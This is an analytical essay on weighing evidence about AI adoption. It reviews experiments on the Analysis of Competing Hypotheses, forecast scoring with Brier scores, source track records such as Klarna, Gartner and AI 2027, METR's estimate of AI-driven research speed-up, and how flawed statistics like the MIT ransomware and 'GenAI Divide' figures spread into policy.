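The *Critical review of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses technique* (2024), by Wilcox and Mandel, covers six experiments. It concludes that ACH has little or no overall benefit for judgment and may do harm, although parts of it may help. Wilcox and Mandel advise intelligence agencies not to require analysts to use ACH.

The results are less independent than the number of papers suggests. The 2018 and 2019 papers on the tribe task describe the same 50 people. Mandel is an author of both papers, the two 2020 experiments, and the review. Most of the evidence on accuracy and coherence therefore comes from overlapping teams with similar methods, and a flaw in those methods could affect all of it. Lehner's and Otzipka's experiments come from other teams, but they had no correct answer for measuring accuracy. Wheaton (2014) also found that people without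 ACH were the most accurate, but Mandel and colleagues say his account, which was not peer reviewed, gives too little detail to interpret.

The experiments differ on whether ACH makes coherence worse. It seemed to do so in tasks with three or four hypotheses but not in the graffiti cases, which had two. That fits the finding that people make mistakes mainly when they judge several possibilities one at a time, though no experiment has varied the number of hypotheses to test this explanation.

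### Adjusting and averaging

Mandel and colleagues found a much larger gain from two calculations they made after the analysts had finished. They first replaced each analyst's probabilities with the closest set that adds up to 100%. For example, if four probabilities add up to 120%, they would subtract five percentage points from each, as long as none fell below zero. They then averaged the adjusted probabilities of several analysts.

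Suppose three analysts judge the four explanations for the drop in VentureBeat's survey.

| | Caution | Respondents | Question | Chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's probabilities | 30% | 60% | 40% | 10% | 140% |
| Ana, adjusted | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Ben's probabilities | 10% | 70% | 20% | 20% | 120% |
| Ben, adjusted | 5% | 65% | 15% | 15% | 100% |
| Chloe's probabilities | 40% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 120% |
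| Chloe, adjusted | 35% | 25% | 25% | 15% | 100% |
| **Average of the adjusted rows** | **20%** | **47%** | **23%** | **10%** | **100%** |

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the best estimate for Respondents were 50%, Ben would be 15 points too high and Chloe 25 too low, but the average of all three would be only 3 points off. The errors would not cancel if all three had read the same misleading article and erred in the same direction.

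The adjustment leaves Ana with 0% for Chance, and under Bayes' rule no later evidence can raise a probability of zero. She could instead divide each of her probabilities by 1.4, which gives 21%, 43%, 29% and 7%. Division also worked slightly better in the tribe task.

There, the adjustment reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, or by 35%. Also averaging the answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9 points, 61% below the original error. Most of the gain from averaging came with small groups. Going from one analyst to two, and from two to three, significantly reduced the error, but adding a fourth or fifth did not. Giving more weight to analysts with more coherent answers did not help.

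These gains look less impressive beside simple guesses. A guess of 25% for each tribe, which uses none of the evidence, would have been off by about 13 points, slightly better than a typical analyst's adjusted probabilities. A guess that ignored the clues and repeated the population shares would have been off by about 10 points, nearly as accurate as the average of 50 analysts. Averaging also reduced the error of random numbers by a similar amount, presumably because the averages drift towards 25% each.

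Averaging did bring out some real knowledge, though. As the groups grew, their rankings of the four tribes came closer to the correct order, which did not happen with random numbers. Adjusting the probabilities to add up to 100% also removed nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the ACH group and the others. The extra error with ACH therefore came mainly from totals above 100%, which a spreadsheet can easily correct. A company that asks three people to judge a claim separately, adjusts their answers and averages them gets most of the benefit with little work.

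### Objections to the experiments

Defenders of ACH can object that the tasks were short and artificial, since analysts seldom get exact percentages and a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues agree, but they see no reason why a method that fails on a tidy problem should work on a messy one. That is a good answer as far as counting inconsistencies goes, because unclear evidence makes the matrix harder to mark reliably.

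The experiments provide weaker evidence about Heuer's first step, in which analysts think of the hypotheses themselves. Researchers supplied the hypotheses in the Iowa, tribe, graffiti and abuse cases, so these experiments could not show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would have missed. That may be its main benefit for the VentureBeat figures. Dhami and colleagues describe two papers on 27 junior engineers, in which people using ACH did not consistently come up with more hypotheses than those using other techniques. The sample was small, and the other techniques were not designed for testing hypotheses.

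Another objection is that the participants had little training. The British analysts had a half-day course, and the people who judged the graffiti cases had a one-slide overview and instructions during the task. More practice might help, as 24 of the 25 ACH analysts applied their scoring rule inconsistently to the evidence. But the half-day course was the one their organisation normally gives, so the experiment tested ACH as that organisation teaches it. In another experiment, with law students, only about a third of those trained in ACH said they had used the matrix. A company that sends its staff on a short course should expect results closer to these than to Heuer's own.

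Most of the experiments also tested people working alone, while agencies often use ACH in teams, where colleagues might notice a missing hypothesis or a badly marked cell. *The CACHE study* (2008), by Convertino and colleagues, tested students who used an online version of ACH alone or in groups of three. Bias fell for people working alone and for groups with mixed views, but grew in groups whose members started with similar views. Since everyone used ACH, the experiment can't show whether teams do better with it than without it. It does suggest that a company should not leave the grading of vendors' claims to a group whose members all favor AI agents from the start.

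Even if ACH doesn't improve judgment, it may still be worth using for the record it leaves, which Heuer calls "an audit trail" in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. None of the experiments measured whether a second person finds more mistakes in a matrix than in a written argument, so this benefit remains possible. But the British analysts' work gives some reason to doubt it, because nine of the 25 in the ACH group reached a final conclusion that did not match their own revised matrix. Where the other group's work could be compared in this way, every conclusion matched the reasoning before it. A reviewer who checked only the matrix would sometimes be checking reasoning that the analyst had not followed.

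Two analysts can also agree about the evidence and still get opposite results. Mandel and colleagues imagine analysts who all see five items as mildly inconsistent with hypothesis A and three items as more strongly inconsistent with hypothesis B. An analyst who readily gives double marks scores A at 5 and B at 6, so A wins. One who almost never does scores A at 5 and B at 3, so B wins. A reviewer could see from the matrix where their marks differ, but not that the analysts differ only in how they use the marks.

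### A fair test on claims about AI agents

A fair test would use surprising figures about AI agents that the researchers can explain. They could ask publishers for the questionnaires, respondent lists and raw counts behind figures that changed sharply, and keep the cases where these records establish why the figure changed. One possible case is the jump in the Census Bureau's rate of AI use when it changed its question. Participants would see the published material without the publisher's name, so that they couldn't look up the answer.

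Such a collection would contain too many changes of wording, because these are easy to document. The researchers could balance it by running their own surveys. In one pair of surveys they would change only the question, in another only how they recruit respondents, and in a third nothing, so any difference in the third pair would be due to chance or to a real change in the few weeks between. They could also ask the same companies twice, some months apart, and check the answers against system logs to find real changes. Twenty cases would be much better than one, since a single case may be unusually easy or hard for a particular method, as the tribe task seems to be hard for counting.

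The participants should be people who do this work, such as buyers, analysts and policy staff. The researchers could assign them at random to one of four groups:

- no particular method
- a prompt to list at least four explanations before reading further
- the full ACH matrix
- a table of priors and likelihoods

Comparing the first two groups would show whether thinking of alternatives is enough on its own. Every group should get the same amount of training and the same time per case, and nobody in the groups without ACH should already use it. Half of each group could work in teams of three. Participants would have to think of the explanations themselves, which the earlier experiments rarely required.

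If the true difference between ACH and no method were as large as the one in the tribe task, an experiment with 25 people per group would detect it only about one time in three. Detecting it four times in five would take nearly 80 people per group, and more if the difference were smaller.

The researchers would measure accuracy by comparing each person's probabilities with the truth, which is 100% for the real cause and 0% for the others. They would measure coherence by checking whether the probabilities add up to 100%. They could measure confirmation bias by showing half the participants an article that favours a wrong explanation before they see the evidence, then checking how far it moves their answers. The researchers should also adjust and average the answers in every group, because a method that beats unaided individuals may still do worse than the adjusted average of three unaided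 people's answers.

Finally, they could test the audit trail by giving the finished analyses to new readers, with mistakes planted in some of them, such as comparing a percentage of all respondents with a percentage of only those with agents. If readers found the mistakes more often in a matrix than in a paragraph, a company would have a good reason to use ACH for claims that other people need to check, even if filling in the matrix didn't make the analyst more accurate.

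## Forecasts and the track records of sources

Samet wanted intelligence services to record how often each source had been right. A grader can keep the same kind of record for companies that make claims about AI agents, and rely on it instead of the companies' reputations. The grader writes down the exact wording and date of each claim, waits until the outcome is clear, and compares the two.

Each entry in a list of a source's forecasts has to describe something a stranger could look up, such as "DBS will extend its credit-memo agents beyond the pilot by September" rather than "Agents will transform banking." Whoever keeps the list also has to write each entry before knowing the outcome, because people who look back tend to pick the predictions that went spectacularly right or wrong.

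### Scoring three forecasts

When a forecast comes with a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all her questions:

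Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

On the Brier score, a perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure, so scores from different sources may not be comparable.

Imagine that an analyst made three forecasts in June 2026 about events that appear earlier in this account.

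| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBS extends its credit-memo agents beyond the 150-person pilot by the end of September | 80% | Yes, in August | 0.04 |
| DBS publishes a measured time saving by the end of September | 60% | No, only a target | 0.36 |
| The Census Bureau's share of businesses using AI passes 22% by 4 October | 70% | Yes, 24.6% | 0.09 |

Her score is 0.49 divided by 3, or 0.16, which is better than guessing. If she had put 95% on the time saving, that one mistake would have added 0.90 to the total before dividing by 3. Exaggerating also worsens the score on average. Someone who believes 70% can expect a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims to be certain.

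Three forecasts are far too few to judge her by, though. If the Census figure had stopped at 21%, the same reasoning would have given her a score of 0.30, worse than answering 50% to every question.

Companies rarely attach probabilities to their statements, so the grader usually has to count how many of their claims proved correct. A source that is right 90% of the time will get three out of three 73% of the time, and one that is right 60% of the time will do so 22% of the time. Three correct claims therefore favour the better source by a likelihood ratio of only 3.4. Even a source that is right 37% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of getting all three right. If a source gets 20 out of 20, the grader can use the same one-in-twenty threshold to rule out an accuracy below 86%, but few companies make 20 checkable claims about agents. Those that do may choose safe ones, so the grader should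 also note how surprising each claim was when the company made it.

### Klarna's 700 agents

In February 2024, the Swedish buy-now-pay-later company Klarna (2024) announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. The company had already frozen hiring outside engineering. In December 2024, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Fortune (2024) that he had presented results through an AI copy of himself to prove that AI could ultimately replace all jobs.

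Then Klarna started hiring people for customer service. Siemiatkowski explained the change in an interview on 8 May 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, and EMARKETER's *Klarna backtracks AI customer service plans* calls it a sharp reversal. But the hiring doesn't show that the 700 figure was false. According to EMARKETER, the new staff were to replace a "few thousand" people who worked for Klarna through outsourcing companies, so the assistant could have been doing the work of 700 people while thousands of others did the rest. OODA Loop reports that Siemiatkowski disputed the headlines and said the assistant still dealt with about 1.3 million errands a month, or the work of about 800 people.

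The two statements are hard to reconcile. In 2024, 2.3 million conversations divided by 700 people came to about 3,300 each per month. A year later, 1.3 million errands divided by 800 people came to about 1,600. At the 2024 rate, the assistant would have been doing the work of about 400 people. Klarna may count conversations and errands differently, or the assistant may have taken on harder cases, but outsiders can't recompute the staff equivalent without the formula. By November 2025 that figure had risen to 853, with $60 million saved, according to GPA's *[Sweden] Klarna claims AI agent can do the work of 853 employees* (2025).

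The 700 therefore stays unscored on the grader's list, as does the forecast of a $40 million profit improvement in 2024, because the later $60 million covers an unstated period. Siemiatkowski's ambition to cut the workforce from 3,800 to 2,000 can't be scored as a miss, since Finextra reports it without a deadline. Klarna's clearest miss is the idea that it could meet customers' needs with so few people. Siemiatkowski conceded to Bloomberg that Klarna had given cost too much weight in its decisions, which also casts some doubt on its 2024 claim that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with people. Klarna's record so far suggests that its counts of chats deserve more trust than its plans for staff.

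### Gartner's cancelled projects

Gartner forecast in 2025 that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027, which is almost 13 months away. The forecast had little support from the start. Outsourcing Today's *Gartner predicts over 40% of Agentic AI projects will be canceled* reprints the release, which cites a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees. Gartner asked them how much their organisations were investing in agents, and the answers can't show how many projects companies will cancel.

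The evidence available so far mostly shows disappointment. Gartner (2025) reported in October that 45% of marketing-technology leaders with agents in pilots or production found that vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Genpact's executives said much the same about their AI initiatives a year later. But a company can be disappointed with a project and keep it. A real test would track what became of each project on a list, and it would need a fixed starting date, because a project that began in late 2027 has had little time to be cancelled.

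The grader needs Gartner's own words for this, because CIO Dive was not the only outlet to change them. The National CIO Review's *Gartner Predicts Most Agentic AI Projects Will Fail by 2027* changed "over 40%" to "most". If companies cancel 45% of these projects, Gartner's forecast will be correct but that headline will be wrong.

The same article mentions another Gartner forecast, that about a third of enterprise software will include agentic components by 2028. In August 2025 Gartner (2025) forecast that 40% of enterprise applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Unless Gartner means something quite different by the two descriptions, it expected a higher share two years sooner. In 2028 it will be natural to quote whichever forecast turned out closer, so both belong on the list now. Checking the 40% forecast will require a list of enterprise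 applications and a decision on whether, say, a chatbot inside a payroll program counts as a task-specific agent. If Gartner does the count, it will be judging its own forecast.

### A forecast for 2025 that has come due

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast that in mid-2025 AI personal assistants would struggle to find wide use while coding agents began to change programmers' work. In DSIT's survey from that spring, about one British business in a hundred used agents, which fits the first part of the forecast. That part was easy to get right, since few new products reach most people within months.

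The scenario's numerical forecasts were riskier. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own forecasts with events and found progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. Second Thoughts objects that the 65% depends heavily on benchmark scores and data centre construction. The speed-up in people's work from AI had reached only 17% of the prediction. AI developers' revenue, the closest measure of adoption, stood at 80%, and according to a reply on the same page it has since overtaken the scenario. *Checking in on AI-2027*, which covers the predictions up to August 2025, finds them only about a month behind.

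These verdicts differ because each grader chose which predictions to include and how to weigh them. These choices are easier to defend if the forecaster publishes them with the forecast.

### Claims from inside an AI company

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because of one piece of evidence from inside a company. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human ones without AI. All the forecasters now think it will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

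Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the team. The main measurement, a composite of many benchmarks, gave 1.9. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI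 development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarized the finding without mentioning that it applied only to well-specified tasks.

The forecast also depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. METR's subjective estimate was about 80%, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. Lifland and colleagues combined the two numbers into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks that this gives AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models but not in the power used for experiments. One model of AI research predicts that if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would speed up by 1.24 times with no further help from AI. He also doubts the informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said that AI made them 12 times faster. OpenAI asked its researchers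 what they would give up to keep their newest models instead of an older one, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies working about 1.3 times faster. The surveys cover different companies, but it is harder to answer carelessly about what you would trade for a tool than about how fast you feel.

Few people can check METR's estimate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Outsiders can recompute the trend from publicly released models, but only METR and Anthropic have seen the rest of the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

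The access mattered. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

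The August forecasts give a rough idea of where the group would stand without METR's report. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast an earlier milestone, AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. Their median dates were January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. By expecting the harder milestone in 2027, Lifland has therefore moved his forecast at least two years earlier. Some of that shift would probably remain without METR's report. Extending Anthropic's graph of how much research its AI does gives late 2027, and extending its employees' reports of how much faster they work gives mid-2028. But both series come from Anthropic, and in May METR (2026) judged an earlier staff survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions.

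The group's own model is also a reason for caution. In August even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November. Someone who started at 4% and thought METR's finding five times as probable if the speed-up was real as if it was not would end at 17%, and reaching even odds would take a likelihood ratio of 24. Lifland and colleagues concluded that something was wrong with the model. That is reasonable if they never fully trusted it, but then the forecasts they build by adjusting it deserve less trust too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks the companies' earlier statements should already have moved people most of the way.

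### Who settles a question about adoption

Lifland's forecast applies only if companies don't slow down, so it will be hard to score if they do. Professional writers of forecasting questions try to deal with such cases in advance. Platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from anyone who signs up, while expert panels put similar questions to an invited group. In both cases, the writer has to turn "Will companies adopt agents?" into a question with one answer by specifying the population, the threshold, the deadline and the source that will decide, and by adding rules for unusual cases. Declaring the answer is called settling or resolving the question.

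A survey nearly always decides whether a forecast about adoption was right, and the choice of survey can determine the answer. For example, whether more than half of large companies will have agents in production in 2026 resolves to yes using Genpact's figure of 79%, but to no using Sinequa's 24%, which counts only "true" agents.

A forecaster who knows that Genpact's survey will resolve a question should predict Genpact's figure. She may believe that a fifth of large companies run real agents, but if she expects respondents to count chatbots, she should answer 95%, which gives her a Brier score of 0.0025. A colleague who knows as much about companies but nothing about Genpact's methods might answer 10% and score 0.81. The first forecaster scores better because she knows how the survey works. A journalist who sees 95% on the platform may report it as independent support for the survey, when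 the forecasters were only guessing what Genpact would publish.

A change in a survey's method can also decide whether a forecast comes true. Anyone who bet in October 2025 that the Census Bureau's rate of AI use would stay below 15% until the end of the year would have lost because the bureau changed its survey's wording. Vendors change their surveys more often and with less explanation, and a vendor may stop publishing its results. On real-money prediction markets, a vendor's employees might also profit from seeing the result early.

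Careful question writers quote the survey question in the fine print, fix the dates of the fieldwork and name a second source in case the first disappears. They can also specify that the forecasting question will be void if the survey's wording changes. Metaculus allows this, and a voided question doesn't affect anyone's score. Official statistics would avoid a vendor's conflict of interest, but they hardly cover agents, so a writer may have to choose between a vendor's survey and no question. If she uses the survey, she can at least name the vendor in the title, as in "Will Genpact report that more than half of executives have agents in production?"

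## How a weak figure reaches policy

A figure can pass through seven kinds of document before it reaches law. Researchers publish a report and a summary, journalists turn the summary into a headline, and somebody adds the headline to a web page of statistics. An official copies the number into a briefing, a politician or expert witness repeats it in testimony, and legislators rely on it when they draft a law. Most figures skip some of these stages, and many go straight from the summary to the briefing. The source's name is often lost along the way. A forecasting question may name Genpact in its title, but a minister who repeats the company's figure in a speech will rarely name it.

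Each writer who repeats a claim shortens it a little. Suppose a security company surveys 200 of its customers in spring 2025, and 60 of them think AI played some part in a recent security incident.

| Stage | Wording | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 60 of the 200 customers we surveyed in spring 2025 believe that AI played a part in an incident | Nothing |
| Summary | In 2025, 30% of companies had an incident involving AI | The sample, and the customers' doubt |
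| Headline | AI attacks hit 30% of companies in 2025 | The definition |
| Statistics page | AI attacks hit 30% of companies every year | The date |
| Briefing | Industry research shows that 30% of companies suffer AI attacks | The company's name, and with it its interest |
| Testimony | Nearly a third of our businesses are under attack from AI | The number itself |
| Law | AI attacks are a serious threat to business | Any sign that there was a figure |

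A weak figure can pass through this chain without anyone lying. An official who reads the briefing can't tell that the company sells protection against AI attacks, or that an "incident involving AI" might be an employee who pasted a password into a chatbot. The figure's influence on legislation is also hard to prove, because legislators rarely put percentages into statutes.

### How citation creates authority

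In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg studied how this happens among scientists, who at least record where their claims come from. Many researchers believed that beta-amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and injures the muscles of patients with a rare muscle disease. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed this belief and mapped the 675 citations connecting them.

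Greenberg found three distortions. The first was citation bias. Four papers with data supporting the belief received 94% of the citations to original data, while six papers whose data weakened or contradicted it received the other 6%. The second was amplification, in which papers with no data of their own passed the belief on. Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations that supported it. Such counts grow quickly. If three reviews cite the same four experiments and five later papers cite all three reviews, there are 60 chains (4 × 3 × 5) but still only four experiments. The third was invention, for example when a scientist cited a hypothesis from another paper as fact.

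Greenberg also used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health. They contained the same distortions, and some applicants used the belief to justify their requests for money.

Amplification is circular reporting on a large scale. Figures about AI spread the same way, but within days instead of years, through web pages that often cite nothing.

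### 80% of ransomware attacks

Ransomware is software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks. Two of the four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, which sells tools for managing cyber risk.

The paper lists ransomware groups that the researchers believed used AI. It counts all 2,272 attacks by eight of these groups, out of a total of 2,811, to get 80.83%. It does not describe checking whether the attackers had used AI in any particular attack. If LockBit, the largest group, had once asked a chatbot to improve a ransom note, all 815 of its attacks in 2024 would have counted. If the eight groups had used AI in a quarter of their attacks, the share would have been about 20%.

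The evidence that the groups used AI is thin. For Akira, with 314 attacks, Siegel and colleagues cite an article whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". They are using a prediction about 2025 to support a count of attacks in 2024, which is close to what Greenberg called invention. For four other groups, they cite general advisories from the US government's cybersecurity agency. Only one of the eight sources has a title that describes the group as already powered by AI. That group, FunkSec, had 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total.

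The total is wrong too. The 2,811 attacks that Siegel and colleagues present as all recorded ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024 are exactly the 2024 attacks by the ten groups in their table, whose attacks over both years add up to 5,562. Eight of the groups carried out 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks, and the other two, Play and Medusa, carried out 340 and 199. So the 80.83% is the eight groups' share of the ten groups' attacks, and it leaves out all other ransomware groups. Siegel and colleagues also call all ten groups "AI-associated", which would make the share 100%. Elsewhere they write that the ten groups account for almost 80% of all ransomware attacks. If so, the eight carried out about 65%, and there is still no evidence of how many of those attacks used AI.

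The paper itself obscures the definition. On the eighth page, Siegel and colleagues attribute the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which roughly describes what they counted. But in the executive summary they write that AI "drives" the attacks, and in the subtitle they call 80% of ransomware attacks "AI-Driven". A journalist who read only the first two pages could not have learned what the figure counted.

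The press picked up the figure in September, after MIT Sloan published an article about the paper on its website. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" the attacks, that attackers were using agents able to run them autonomously, and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) reported that adversaries used AI 80.8% of the time, which turns a count of groups into a measure of how often they used AI. Mugglehead applied the 80% to the world's latest ransomware attacks rather than to the paper's sample. TechRadar's headline was *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* (2025), but the other 20% were the attacks by Play and Medusa, and Siegel and colleagues never claimed that those attacks were free of AI.

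Security researchers criticized the paper that autumn. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Kevin Beaumont called its findings "almost complete nonsense" and said it treats Emotet, malware he said had been gone for years, as driven by AI. Marcus Hutchins mocked the method. MIT Sloan replaced the paper with a note saying it was updating the paper after recent reviews. Siegel replied that its main points were that attackers are using more AI, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies can prepare. Those points are reasonable, but if a way to measure attackers' use of AI still has to be found, a figure given to two decimal places is hard to justify.

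The critics were right about the method, as the paper's tables show. Beaumont also made a stronger claim, quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, that ransomware made with generative AI "is not a thing". He based this on his own work and on reports from companies that respond to attacks. His claim deserves some weight, but one flawed count doesn't show that the true share is zero.

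Critics also complained about the authors' interests. Techzine reports that two MIT professors sit on the board of Safe Security, which funds the collaboration, though Beaumont first described the position as a seat on a technical advisory board. The paper's title page shows the connection between MIT and Safe Security by giving the job titles of the two Safe Security employees. But the paper has no statement of interests, and it cites Safe Security's blog where it recommends using AI to measure cyber risk. A reader of the September headlines would have learned none of this and would probably have taken "MIT" as a sign of independence.

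The figure spread further than its correction. MIT Sloan's website now carries Church's article, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, under a new title, with a note that the editors have removed references to the paper. But TechRadar's first story still had the 80% figure in March 2026, and Sivesind's article still had it in July. In August 2026, Cyber Security News' *AI-Powered Ransomware Is the Emerging Threat That Could Bring Down Your Organization* still included it among other statistics, in the present tense. Pixel Envy notes that the same TechRadar journalist reported both the claim and its collapse. Someone searching for a ransomware statistic may find either story, and the first is more useful if they need a striking number.

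No known official paper cites the 80% figure. One may still exist, because officials also use figures in briefings they don't publish.

### 95% of organisations

Another MIT figure spread further and faster. In *The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025, Challapally, Pease and colleagues at MIT's NANDA project wrote that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. They had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

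The 95% appears to come from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool.

| Share of organisations that had | General chatbots, such as ChatGPT | Tools built for a specific task |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated them | 80% | 60% |
| Run a pilot | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented them | 40% | 5% |

The headline uses only the right-hand column. Of every 100 organisations, 40 never looked into task-specific tools, another 40 looked into them but ran no pilot, 15 ran an unsuccessful pilot, and five ran a successful one. The 95% with "zero return" includes the 80 organisations that never piloted a tool. Among the 20 that did, one in four succeeded.

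*Fortune*'s headline in August was that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. By the chart's figures, 75% of pilots of task-specific tools failed, as did 20% of chatbot pilots. The journalists were not solely to blame, because Challapally and colleagues wrote that just 5% of integrated AI pilots were extracting millions in value. That statement can easily be read the same way, but extracting millions is a much stricter standard than success.

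The bar for success was also loose because a task-specific tool counted if users or executives said it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. Executives' impressions of such effects are poor evidence, given that programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed. Headlines left out the warning from Challapally and colleagues that their figures were only "directionally accurate" because they came from interviews and not company accounts.

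The sample is also small. If the 5% describes the 52 organisations, it amounts to two or three of them. Even with a random sample, three successes would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 16%, and the researchers did not choose the organisations at random. Critics also objected that the report does not give enough data to show how its 95% figure was calculated.

On 19 August, the day after *Fortune*'s story, the Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares fell by about 1.5%. Nvidia, which makes AI chips, lost about 3.5%, and the software company Palantir about 9%. Some journalists partly blamed the MIT report, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also just told reporters that investors were overexcited about AI. The report may have influenced traders, but nobody has measured the effect, if any, and there is no proof that its figure changed a government decision.

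The researchers also had an interest in the result. NANDA develops ways for AI agents from different makers to find each other and work together. Its report argues that most tools fail because they don't remember or learn, recommends agents that do, and lists NANDA's own technology among the foundations for them. A high failure rate for today's tools strengthens that argument, much as Wood Mackenzie's stalled projects helped introduce its new platform. The diagnosis could still be right, and a careful official could have used what the interviewees said had gone wrong with their pilots without citing the 95% figure.

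### One breach in six

An IBM figure reached an official document. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) covers 600 organisations that lost data between March 2024 and February 2025. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, interviewed 3,470 people at these organisations, and IBM paid for the study, analysed the data and published the results. In the executive summary, IBM writes that 16% of breaches "reportedly involved attackers using AI", but the detailed findings omit "reportedly". A callout near the front has "1 in 6" in large type and describes the attacks as "AI-driven". The press release, IBM (2025), is closer to the data and refers to "attackers using AI tools".

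On 31 October 2025 the US House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) published a fact sheet on cyber threats. The committee wrote that one in six data breaches "in 2025" involved attacks "driven by artificial intelligence", and credited "IBM" without naming the report.

The committee's phrase is nearly the same as the one in IBM's callout. But "driven by" suggests that AI ran the attack, while IBM's question seems to have covered any use of AI by the attacker, even using a chatbot to correct the spelling in one email. Most of the cases were AI-written phishing or similar messages (37%) and deepfakes, which are faked voices or images (35%). If each organisation counts once, the 16% represents 96 of the 600 organisations, of which about 36 reported AI-written messages.

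It is also unclear how the victims could know whether AI wrote an email, since a person who writes well can produce an equally fluent one and many victims never identify the attacker. The interviewees may have counted some emails written by people and missed some written by AI, and IBM does not estimate either error. The only sign of this problem in the summary was the word "reportedly", which was missing by the time the figure reached Congress.

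The date also changed. Ten of the twelve months that IBM studied were in 2024, so "in 2025" is the year of the report, not of the breaches. The sheet doesn't describe IBM's sample either. IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach of between 2,960 and 113,620 records, so the figure can't show how likely a company is to suffer an AI attack. It also excludes the largest thefts, some of which the committee describes later in the same document.

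IBM's interest is easy to miss. It sells security products that use AI, and the same report finds that breaches cost $1.9 million less at organisations that made extensive use of AI in their defences. A knowledgeable reader could guess at this interest from the credit "Source: IBM", whereas the newspapers gave readers less to go on for the 80% figure. The trade press then repeated IBM's figure with the same credit. ExecutiveGov placed it in a paragraph about North Korea's use of AI, where a hurried reader might take it to mean that North Korea was behind one breach in six.

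The next version of the statistic was worse, because it appears to compare shares of two different totals. In July 2026 IBM (2026) announced that one in four "malicious breaches" were AI-enabled, "a 56% increase over last year". IBM evidently calculated this from a rise from 16% to 25%. But the 16%, from the 2025 report, was a share of all breaches, including those caused by human error and computer failures. Only 51% of the breaches in that report were malicious. If they included all the breaches with AI, the comparable figure for 2025 is 16 divided by 51, or 31%, and AI's share of malicious breaches fell to 25% in 2026.

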